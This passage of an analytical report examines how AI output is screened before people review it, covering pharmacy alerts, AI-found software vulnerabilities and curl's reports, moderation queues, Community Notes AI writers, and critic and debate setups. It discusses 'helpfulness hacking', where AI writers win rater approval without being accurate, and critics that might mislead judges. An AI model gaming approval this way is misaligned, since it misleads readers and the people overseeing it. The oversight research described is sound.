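The pharmacists at different hospitals also disagreed about what made an alert useful, although they had trained together to apply the same criteria. Under those criteria, an alert was useful if it prompted a closer look and contributed to a decision. At hospital A, they rated 86% of alerts as useful, even though only 14% led to an intervention. At hospital B, they rated 26.5% as useful, the same share that needed an intervention. If an operator compares screens by asking the screeners how useful the alerts are, the results may reflect differences between the screeners rather than between the screens.

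Before these tests, pharmacists had reviewed 667 alerts in two pilot rounds and found that 13% were technically wrong. The program sometimes used outdated laboratory results or miscalculated how long a patient had been on treatment. The researchers revised nine rules and added six. In the later tests, at least 93% of the alerts were technically correct.

### Security firms that check an AI's findings

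Software security has the opposite problem to PharmaCheck's. Most of the reported flaws that specialists review are real, but the specialists cannot review enough of them. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. The software's maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide what to do about each vulnerability.

Six outside security firms check the findings before the maintainers see them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the procedure. A firm, or sometimes Anthropic itself, first reproduces the problem and reassesses how serious it is. If the problem is real, the reviewers look for an existing fix and write a detailed report for the maintainers. Anthropic's public dashboard gives these totals for 2 November 2026:

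| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by a security firm | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly, without the independent check | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms had reviewed 17% of the candidates, and fewer than a third of the bugs they confirmed had reached the maintainers. Someone had already reported some of the others, but Anthropic says many are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

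The backlog of unreviewed candidates is growing. In early October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported totals of over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. A few weeks later, there were almost 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews.

Faster screening would shift the backlog to the maintainers, who have to design and release the fixes. They take two weeks on average to patch a serious bug, and by May some had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported vulnerabilities, or 6%, by 22 May, according to dashboard text quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By November they had patched 12% of 5,087. Patches lag behind reports, so the share should keep rising, but for now the models find flaws much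 faster than people fix them.

The dashboard does not break down the 629 patches by route, so it cannot show whether reports that a firm has checked are more likely to lead to a fix than reports that came straight from the model. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether screening helps.

### Why the 94.2% does not apply to the other candidates

The firms did not review a random sample of the 37,966 candidates, so multiplying that number by 94.2% (almost 36,000) may not give an accurate count of vulnerabilities. Anthropic prioritises findings that look critical or highly serious, and the models may be right about these more or less often than about the rest.

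The full list is also very mixed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a candidate as every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produced, before any triage. A reproducible crash is easier to confirm than a theory about how an attacker might combine two settings, and the unreviewed candidates may include more such theories. If half of the 31,590 unreviewed candidates were valid, the total would be about 21,800 instead of 36,000. Only a review of a random sample could show which figure is closer.

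A valid finding may also be of little use to maintainers. The 94.2% includes bugs that others had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers cannot normally reach the affected code. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

In Anthropic's May figures, the confirmation rate depended heavily on the standard used. By then the firms had assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical in severity. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but agreed that the severity was high or critical for only 62.4%. Anthropic applied the lower rate to all 6,202 findings that the model had rated this way and estimated that nearly 3,900 would be confirmed as high or critical. This extrapolation is safer because it stays within the group of findings that the firms had been reviewing, but it still assumes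 that the reviewed findings were typical of that group.

The 94.2% is a positive predictive value, so it also does not measure how many vulnerabilities the models missed, or how many of the 367 findings that the firms rejected were real. A later section covers methods that operators can use to estimate how many real findings were rejected.

### Why some maintainers asked for unscreened reports

More than 60% of the reports sent by November had not gone through the independent check. Maintainers had specifically requested some of these unchecked reports. As of May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 unchecked findings, and the model had rated 175 of them high or critical in severity.

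The main reason to skip the check is speed. A vulnerability remains open to attack while it waits for review, and an attacker with a similar AI model may find it independently. Maintainers also know which parts of their software people use and how, so they can sometimes judge a finding faster than an outside firm.

In October 2026, Anthropic turned this into a regular service called OSS Scanner. Enrolled projects receive findings directly from the models. On its *OSS Scanner* page, Anthropic recommends the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious vulnerabilities, and warns that many others are overwhelmed.

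### What AI reports did to curl

The maintainers of curl first struggled with false AI reports and now struggle with reports that are mostly true. curl is a tool and code library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations. Six people assess its security reports, according to *The 2026 curl team* (Stenberg, 2026). Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project, is one of them.

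curl used to pay rewards for confirmed vulnerabilities. By October 2024 it had received 477 reports. Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024) classes 15.4% of them as vulnerabilities, 19.4% as ordinary bugs and 65.3% as neither. In 2025, people began to send in large numbers of flaws that AI models had made up, and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities fell below 5%.

Stenberg tried several low-effort ways to screen reports. A new form required people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it, LWN reports. Bans failed because anyone could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within 16 hours and none described a vulnerability, according to ITPro. At the end of that month, curl stopped paying rewards.

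By spring, reports of invented flaws had almost disappeared. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) says that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15% to 16%, and that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) had described three or four reports a week, but about ten arrived each day during part of October 2026, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October.

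Assessing a vulnerability report takes hours to days, and higher-quality reports take longer, according to *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, slides for a talk by Stenberg (2026). A maintainer can reject a report about a function that does not exist as soon as someone looks for the function. A real bug that appears only with an odd combination of settings requires more thought, because someone has to work out whether an attacker could use it.

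AI models are still poor at telling a bug from a vulnerability, as Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop*, although human reporters are too. The distinction matters because a vulnerability, unlike an ordinary bug, requires the curl team to establish which versions it affects, write a public advisory and coordinate with whoever reported it.

In late October, curl joined OSS Scanner. On 5 November, an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, of which the model rated one as medium in severity and 44 as low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

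| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability (all low severity) | 5 (11.1%) |
| Ordinary bug | 36 (80%) |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong finding recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 findings (91%) identified real problems. This is close to the security firms' 94.2%, although the firms judged different findings by a different standard.

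A firm that checked only whether each finding was real would therefore have removed just four of the 45, saving curl little work. If it also shared the team's view of what counts as a vulnerability, it could have relabelled another 36 as ordinary bugs. The label affects how urgently the maintainers respond. The same email listed 23 other findings as ordinary bugs, and the team had not yet analysed them almost two weeks later. Relabelling the 36 would have let the maintainers set them aside too, without losing the information.

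The team had recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, which explains part of the low confirmation rate. Even so, ordinary bugs made up 80% of these reports, compared with about 43% of the reports curl received from all sources earlier in the year. Stenberg considers the findings high-quality and is glad to have the bugs fixed, but he may withdraw curl from the service if the findings remain so minor.

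curl's other response has been to find more screeners. Since 26 October, anyone who finds a vulnerability of low or medium severity has had to report it in public, where outsiders can help to assess it and check the fix. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that each report takes as much work as before and that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the flaws. The team accepts this for minor vulnerabilities and still handles the serious ones in private.

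### What limits each screen

PharmaCheck's pharmacists had time to look at all 447 alerts and found that four in five did not justify contacting a doctor. Their screening was limited by the relevance of the alerts rather than the number of pharmacists. Dropping or repairing a few rules would have made the alerts better.

The security firms are limited by how many findings their reviewers can check. They confirm nearly everything they examine, so making the models more accurate would save them little work. If all 6,376 findings they reviewed had been valid, they would have avoided 367 fruitless reviews, and 31,590 candidates would still be waiting for review. They need more reviewers, faster ways to reproduce a finding, or a better way to choose which findings to review first.

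Finding flaws with AI costs so little that the capacity to screen them is likely to remain scarce. In his slides, Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes per finding, the labour for sorting them came to $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan. Many of the reports curl receives take much longer than 30 minutes.

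At curl, irrelevant findings take up time that the maintainers need for serious ones. Specialists can save such time by checking the criteria before the AI produces anything. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, did this before scanning their code. Its security team reviewed each project's threat model, a description of the attacks that the software should withstand. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that scans with a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less and that maintainers could limit the findings to those within the model. The pharmacists who corrected the Korean program's rules saved work in the same way, since one correction keeps the same false alarm from recurring.

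Projects could also have an AI model do the first check, as Anthropic recommends. Walton (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replies that a project would then need very thorough tests, because people would be overseeing less of the work. Tests can show that a bug is real, but most of the 36 ordinary bugs Anthropic reported to curl would probably have passed such a check, because Anthropic supplied files for reproducing the problems. A maintainer would still have had to decide whether any of them put users at risk.

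## What does content moderation show about screening before human review?

Social media platforms can have people check only a tiny share of what users post. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023, or about 4 million posts per reviewer each month. Software therefore decides most cases and chooses which ones people review.

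Ordinary moderation software screens posts rather than the work of another AI system. X's Community Notes programme is closer to the pipelines in earlier sections, because AI models write fact-checking notes, other models filter them, and volunteers decide which appear.

### The moderation queue

A classifier estimates how harmful each new post is. Platforms typically remove posts automatically if they score above an upper threshold, keep those below a lower one, and send the rest to human reviewers. This makes sense if harm is equally hard to predict for all kinds of posts, because reviewers are then most likely to change the outcome for borderline posts.

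*Learning to defer* is the study of when a model should hand a case to a person. Lykouris and Weng point out that the most borderline posts are not always the ones most worth reviewing. Suppose posts of one type are equally likely to do 1 unit of harm or 1 unit of good. Whether the software keeps or removes them all, it loses an average of 0.5 units per post compared with perfect decisions. Posts of another type do 5 units of good 90% of the time and 20 units of harm 10% of the time. The software keeps them because they do 2.5 units of good on average, but it loses an average of 2 units per post by keeping the harmful ones. Reviewing a post of the second type therefore prevents four times as much loss on average, even though the first type is more borderline.

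Fixed thresholds also don't adjust to the length of the queue. During a surge, posts may wait so long that most of their audience sees them before a reviewer does. In a quiet period, reviewers may have time to check posts that the software decided alone.

Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that accounts for both problems. Let *r* be the expected loss per hour from the better automatic decision, *ℓ* the number of hours for which people will view the post, and *Q* the number of similar posts already waiting. The software refers the post if

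w × r × ℓ > Q

where *w* is a weight that the operator chooses. As the queue grows, a post needs more at stake to join it. In simulations, this rule did substantially better than rules that ignored congestion. However, the model assumes that reviewers always judge posts correctly.

The classifier also learns only from the posts that people review. If it confidently removes a harmless type of post, reviewers never see posts of that type and cannot correct the mistake. Lykouris and Weng therefore reserve a place in the queue for a post whose review would improve future decisions, even if the post itself matters little. They allow only one such post at a time, to avoid using up the reviewers' capacity. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies language models backed by overloaded experts, where feedback also arrives only after an expert completes a review.

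### What appeals show about wrong removals

Appeals provide some evidence about false rejections, which in moderation are posts that a platform wrongly removed. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge moderation decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them.

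The error rate across all decisions could differ from 30%, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, and many who could appeal never do. The figures also combine decisions by software with decisions by people, so they cannot show how often the classifiers alone were wrong.

Meta estimates in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that more than 90% of all removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. About one removal in ten was therefore a mistake, but Meta wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all items posted. The share of all items wrongly removed is close to the false rejection rate, because nearly all posts are acceptable. This rate can change suddenly. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in the fourth quarter of 2025.

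Outside reviewers disagree with platforms more often, though they also see a selected set of cases. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers a year of disputes about six platforms. When the centre could examine the content, it overturned 52% of decisions to remove posts and 63% of decisions to leave them up. In another 7,378 cases, mostly about suspended accounts, the platform did not supply the content and the centre ruled for the user by default. Counting those cases would raise the overall share of overturned decisions from 59% to 88%, but default rulings don't show whether the platforms had judged correctly.

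Platforms also have to report how accurate their automated moderation is. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compiled the first reports in the EU's new common format, which cover the second half of 2025. The table shows some of the platforms' self-reported figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Positive predictive value | Catch rate |
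|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| YouTube, user content | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, ads | 98% | 96% | 99.96% |

Violations are rare, so Facebook's software can miss almost half of them and still have an accuracy that rounds to 100%. A classifier that never removed anything would also be almost perfectly accurate.

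The difference between YouTube's two catch rates suggests platforms may not all measure the same thing. Trujillo and colleagues found other inconsistencies too. LinkedIn reported taking 4.01 million actions on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the EU's database of individual decisions contained only 0.15 million.

### Notes written by AI and rated by volunteers

Community Notes lets volunteers attach short notes to misleading posts on X, usually with links to sources. Other volunteers rate each proposed note, and X shows it to everyone if people who normally disagree find it helpful. Since September 2025, members of the public have also been able to connect AI systems that propose notes.

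Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe and evaluate this system in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which also built the largest AI writer, the Community Writer. They are therefore evaluating their own product, though they have published the writer's code. Unless noted otherwise, their figures cover 2 to 29 June 2026.

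The volunteers' scoring system determines what the screen has to predict. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives its central formula, which estimates the rating that person *u* will give note *n*:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

Ratings are 0 for not helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 1 for helpful. μ is the overall average, i_u is how generously the person usually rates, and f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the person and the note. The product f_u f_n accounts for people who like a note because it matches their views. i_n is the note's helpfulness score. To earn Helpful status, a note must score at least 0.40, have a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and pass several smaller checks.

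The formula also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. If a note has *k* ratings that average r̄ once the other terms are subtracted, its score is about r̄ × k / (k + 9). A note with 10 ratings therefore needs an r̄ of at least 0.76, while a note with 50 needs only 0.47. This protects against a few lucky or coordinated votes, but it leaves many good notes waiting for more ratings.

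About 9% of Community Notes proposed on X appear publicly. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that 88.5% of notes stayed at "needs more ratings". Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that met every requirement except the minimum score in a reconstruction of X's main scoring formula. About a third would have reached that score with enough additional ratings like those they already had.

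Each rating a volunteer gives to a hopeless note is one fewer for a note that might succeed. Readers may also assume that a post without a note is accurate (the implied truth effect), when it may only have attracted too few raters.

### The admission test and the quota

A new AI writer first submits practice notes that volunteers do not see. X checks the 50 most recent ones automatically:

- At least 95% must have links that work.
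- A classifier must find no harassment or abuse in at least 98%.
- A model called ClaimOpinion predicts whether people will find a note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the bottom fifth of past Helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

None of these tests checks whether a note is true or whether its source supports it. They also stopped few applicants. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, 32 passed and published notes, 15 passed but published none, 13 did not submit the required 50 notes, and 5 failed the ClaimOpinion check.

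After admission, how many notes a writer can submit each day depends on its *hit rate*, which is the number of Helpful notes minus the number of Not Helpful ones, divided by all the notes counted. One version covers the past 14 days and leaves out undecided notes with fewer than 10 ratings, so that writers are not penalized for choosing posts that few people see.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
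|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

Doubling the hit rate from 10% to 20% lets a writer submit ten times as many notes. An AI writer with the average human record, 10.4% Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful, would have a hit rate of 1.4% and could submit only about five notes a day. A writer's limit drops to two a day if at least 8 of its last 10 notes with a verdict were Not Helpful. A separate rule limits writers to five times their recent daily average to keep them from expanding too quickly.

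The quota penalizes AI writers for wasting volunteers' time. Without it, developers could submit unlimited notes and would have little reason to filter them. The curl maintainers discussed in the last section had no such protection and had to sort through whatever people sent.

### From 76,787 drafts to 946 Helpful notes

X gives AI writers four feeds of posts that may need a note. The smallest contains posts for which several users have requested a note. The largest includes posts with weaker signals, such as a single user asking X's chatbot Grok whether a post is true. The table shows what happens to posts from the largest feed as they go through the Community Writer.

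| Stage | Posts | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Entered the feed | 682,889 | – |
| Selected as likely to earn a Helpful note | 116,649 | 17.1% |
| Received a draft | 76,787 | 65.8% |
| Had a note submitted to volunteers | 8,981 | 11.7% |
| Earned Helpful status | 946 | 10.5% |

The first model selects posts using their content, their author's history and how people have reacted to them. Human notes provide a partial check on its mistakes, because people can write about any post. Of all posts with a Helpful note written by a person, 73.4% were in the feed and 55.8% remained after selection. The model dropped about a quarter of the posts in the feed that had such notes, while removing 83% of the feed overall. Some of the dropped posts may have reached the writer later through a smaller feed with stricter entry requirements.

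Two versions of Grok then research the remaining posts. Either can decline to write if the post needs no context or the evidence is too weak. Otherwise, each produces up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion chooses the best from each version. The drafts then go to AI models that Miller and colleagues call "rejectors":

- The Helpfulness Rejector predicts whether volunteers will rate the note Helpful. It is more lenient when users have shown more demand for a note.
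- The Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with 100 of the writer's recent Helpful notes and 100 that volunteers disliked, looking for repeated mistakes.
- The Screenshot Rejector examines images of the post and the cited pages. If a note says that a photograph comes from an earlier event, the source must show the same photograph.
- The Revision Rejector decides whether a second note on the same post differs enough from the first to justify more ratings.

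Together, these filters stopped the drafts for 88% of the posts that had any. On the smallest feed, where demand was stronger, the figure was 72%. On both feeds, 10.5% of submitted notes earned Helpful status, so stricter screening apparently made up for the weaker selection of posts.

The deletion model continues the screening after submission. Every minute, it uses the ratings to predict whether the note will succeed. It can withdraw a note after three ratings if its confidence is very high, and the confidence threshold is lower from five ratings onwards. Withdrawal frees volunteers to rate something else. It can also help the writer's hit rate, because a deleted note still counts as a submission but avoids the extra penalty for a Not Helpful verdict.

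### Does the screen save the volunteers' time?

The Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of Helpful ones, while its notes received 22% of all ratings. That is about a quarter as many ratings per Helpful note as for the other writers combined. Of the ratings on its notes, 29% went to notes that became Helpful, compared with 17% for the best human writers.

These figures suggest that the whole system uses volunteers' time well, but they do not isolate the effect of the rejectors. The deletion model directly reduces the number of ratings. The Community Writer also avoids posts that are unlikely to earn a Helpful note. When another writer had also proposed a note, the Community Writer had submitted the first surviving one 60% of the time. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for differences in AI writers' feeds or running costs.

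AI notes seem to add to human ones rather than just replace them. Among posts with a Helpful note, 42% had only AI-written proposals and 30% had only human ones. Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. But some of those posts might never have attracted a human writer, and others might have attracted one if the AI had not proposed a note first.

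For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built their own AI note writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and they compared these notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Their evaluation is independent of the Community Writer, though Li and Bakker had earlier worked with three members of the Community Notes team on a proposal for AI-written notes, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025).

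Of the AI notes, 13.1% earned Helpful status, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. Timing probably explains much of this gap. X showed posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes were written before the AI's. The median AI note received 22 ratings, while the median human note received 51. Under the scoring formula, notes with fewer ratings are less likely to qualify.

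Individual ratings favoured the AI notes. Politically moderate raters scored them about 0.10 higher than human notes on the scale from 0 to 1. The advantage shrank towards both political extremes, more steeply on the right. To make the comparison fairer, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. When the same person rated both kinds of note on a post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, 16% favoured the AI and 13% favoured the human.

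These results support the claim that volunteers like AI notes at least as much as human ones. They provide little evidence about the value of screening, because Li and Bakker used simpler filters and did not run a version without any filters.

### Predicting approval or predicting truth?

Most of this screen predicts whether volunteers will approve of a note, not whether the note is accurate. The operators chose this target because the programme's founding principle is that users decide what appears. But if volunteers tend to believe a certain kind of error, a model that predicts their votes accurately will let notes with that error through.

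In their 2025 proposal, Li and colleagues warned of this danger, which they called "helpfulness hacking", in which AI writers learn to produce polished, neutral-sounding notes that persuade raters without being accurate. Training a writer on human approval can cause this, and so can selecting among its drafts. The Community Writer produces up to six drafts per post and uses ClaimOpinion to choose among them. If ClaimOpinion overrates confident wording, it will tend to choose the most confident drafts, whether or not they are correct.

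Defenders of the system can reply that approval is unusually hard to win. A note that appeals to only one political side gains little, because the formula attributes that support to shared views. A writer would have to persuade people who normally disagree with each other and who can follow the links themselves. A study by Allen and colleagues, cited by Miller and colleagues, found that 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate.

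This is good evidence that the volunteers' approval has been associated with accuracy, at least on a subject with many authoritative sources. But the study appeared in 2024, before X admitted AI writers, so it cannot show whether that association holds when software selects notes for their expected approval. Agreement between opposing sides also protects mainly against partisan errors, because people on both sides may accept a plausible statistic that does not appear in the cited source.

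*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) is less reassuring about health notes. It describes an AI system that checks a note's relevance and correctness before judging whether it is helpful. Of the notes that people had rated Helpful, 11.7% failed the system's relevance check and 14.0% failed its correctness check. Two experts reviewed these notes, some of which had little connection with the evidence they cited. The paper concludes that raters often reward fluent writing over factual rigour. Its standard differs from the vaccine study's, so the two studies' error rates are not directly comparable.

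The tags that raters attached to explain their votes in Li and Bakker's study also suggest that approval depends on more than accuracy. Raters were more likely to credit the AI notes with good sources (58% of favourable ratings, compared with 51% for human notes) and less likely to call them argumentative or biased (15% of critical ratings, compared with 22%). But they called the two kinds of note incorrect about equally often, in 24% and 23% of critical ratings. The favourable and critical ratings both include ratings of "somewhat helpful". The AI's clearest weakness was writing unnecessary notes, often because it took a joke or an opinion literally.

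Screening notes by predicted approval may also steer AI writers towards claims that are easy to check. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that when a claim was harder to check, raters were slightly more likely to say a note missed key points, but no more likely to call it incorrect. Evidence against such claims is often incomplete, so even an accurate note may not satisfy raters. A screen trained on past ratings would tend to reject these notes, although readers may need them most.

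An operator can reduce these problems by also checking facts directly. The Screenshot Rejector does this when it compares a photograph with its supposed source. X's Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026, go further by estimating a draft's accuracy and inviting people to correct it. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. The AI was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected facts or added context, and notes improved most when someone had challenged the draft's main claim. People were therefore finding important problems in drafts that had already passed the automatic checks.

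The system can retry a failed note up to ten times, which weakens those checks. If each attempt produced a bad draft with an independent 10% chance of passing, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of ten passed. Collaborative notes earned Helpful status less often than notes written by people or AI alone. De and colleagues identify a shortage of raters as a major reason, so asking people for corrections as well as votes does not remove the limit on their time.

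### Rejected drafts are never rated

Volunteers never see the drafts that the rejectors stop, so nobody knows how many would have earned Helpful status. On the largest feed, the filters stopped the drafts for 67,806 posts. If 1.4% of those drafts would have succeeded, the filters discarded as many Helpful notes as the 946 they let through. The 10.5% success rate of submitted notes doesn't show how many of the stopped drafts would have succeeded, because the rejectors selected the submitted notes for their likely success.

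When the Community Writer processes a very new post without submitting a note, it may try again after 45 minutes. During the evaluation, 58 posts earned a Helpful note this way, so the first attempt missed an opportunity on each. This is limited evidence about screening, since the fault may lie with the selection model, the writers or the rejectors, and users may also have supplied new information in the meantime.

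Missing ratings can make a rejector's mistakes last longer, as in the moderation queue. If the Recent Context Rejector wrongly blocks a type of note, no new ratings arrive to show that volunteers would have liked it. The rejector lists only the 100 most recent failures, so an old failure eventually drops off and that type of note gets another chance. The deletion model is easier to check because it predicts from early ratings, and Miller and colleagues can test those predictions on notes by other writers that stayed up long enough to receive a final verdict.

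## Can an AI critic help a judge who cannot check the work alone?

An AI critic looks for errors in another model's output and reports them to a judge. The method depends on a reported error being easier to check than to find. In the anticoagulant example, a doctor who could not have worked out the dose alone can still look at the kidney result that the critic points to.

### Answer, critique and judgement

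In the simplest arrangement, one model produces an answer, a critic writes a single critique, and the judge reads both and accepts or rejects the answer. The critic may agree with the answer.

Debate continues the exchange after the initial critique. In the version that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems compete to convince the judge, so each has a reason to expose flaws in the other's argument. Researchers often compare critique and debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for its own answer and nobody replies.

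Early experiments on debate gave mixed results, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. But the advantage shrinks when judges can read the text too, so part of the gain comes from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacks. Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave weak AI judges mathematics, coding and logic problems with nothing hidden from the judges, and found that debate had smaller gains over consultancy.

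### CriticGPT

OpenAI built CriticGPT in 2024 to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers trained it, mostly on programs with planted bugs. A contractor added a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT had written, described the bug, and ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings and used its scores to train CriticGPT.

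CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with ChatGPT's own errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false claims, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would help raters most. When contractors edited the critiques, they often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques were about as complete as the originals and contained fewer false claims. According to OpenAI, a second trainer preferred the edited critiques to those of an unassisted person more than 60% of the time.

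In one test that resembles a screen before a final judge, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that one contractor had already rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, another contractor read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged the problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When contractors rechecked "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

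The critic chose the answers in the first group, so the gap does not show how much reading a critique improves a person's judgement of the same answer. Some contractors may also have believed problems the critic invented. In about three-quarters of cases, the critic's report did not substantially lower the rating.

### When a critique helped an AI judge

Elasky and colleagues tested critics on 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid. They chose these tasks because software can check whether an answer is right. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the critic had no extra evidence to reveal.

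In each pairing, a stronger model wrote the answers and acted as critic, and a weaker model judged. The critic read the proposed answer and chose whether to agree with it. In the full debate, both sides then replied to each other. The researchers compared this with consultancy.

They scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. For each kind of answer, *P* is the share of the judge's labels of that kind that are correct, and *R* is the share of such answers that the judge identifies. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 70% of answers are right, a judge that labels every answer right has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of 0.41.

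| Task | Answerer and critic (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
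| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

The 14-point gain on programming depends partly on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the judge did better under consultancy and the gain fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate.

In the three pairings that improved, the judges accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers but rejected right answers about as often as before. A judge that had merely become stricter would have rejected more right answers too. The critic could point to an input on which a program failed, or a square in the grid that did not fit the proposed rule. The judge could check either without solving the whole problem.

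Consultancy has the opposite effect. Hearing only the case for an answer made judges more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap with debate, so debate's benefit came from the criticism rather than the extra computing.

### A better critic, and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps under two conditions. The critic must tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can from the answer alone, and the judge must treat the critique as a claim to verify.

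The first of these explains why a stronger model is not automatically a useful critic. In all five pairings, the stronger model could solve more problems than the judge and was better at checking answers than at producing them. But in two pairings, the judge had almost nothing to gain from the critic. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at spotting wrong answers, and the critic in the pairing of smaller Qwen models was only 0.7 points better.

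To find out whether judges verified the critiques, the researchers reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairings, judges worked through the problem in 91% to 100% of the reviewed cases with a critic present. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one, and the smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. These two judges summarised the critic's opinion as if it were testimony and stopped checking the answer.

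With only five pairings, this explanation is still a hypothesis. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show whether the failure of one alone would remove the benefit. Both conditions may also just reflect how capable the models are.

It is also uncertain how much the judge's checking adds. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's, so an operator who used the critic's opinion as the verdict would have done about as well on this measure. Checking should matter more when a critic is careless or has something to gain from misleading the judge, but the critics in this experiment were free to agree and were not rewarded for winning.

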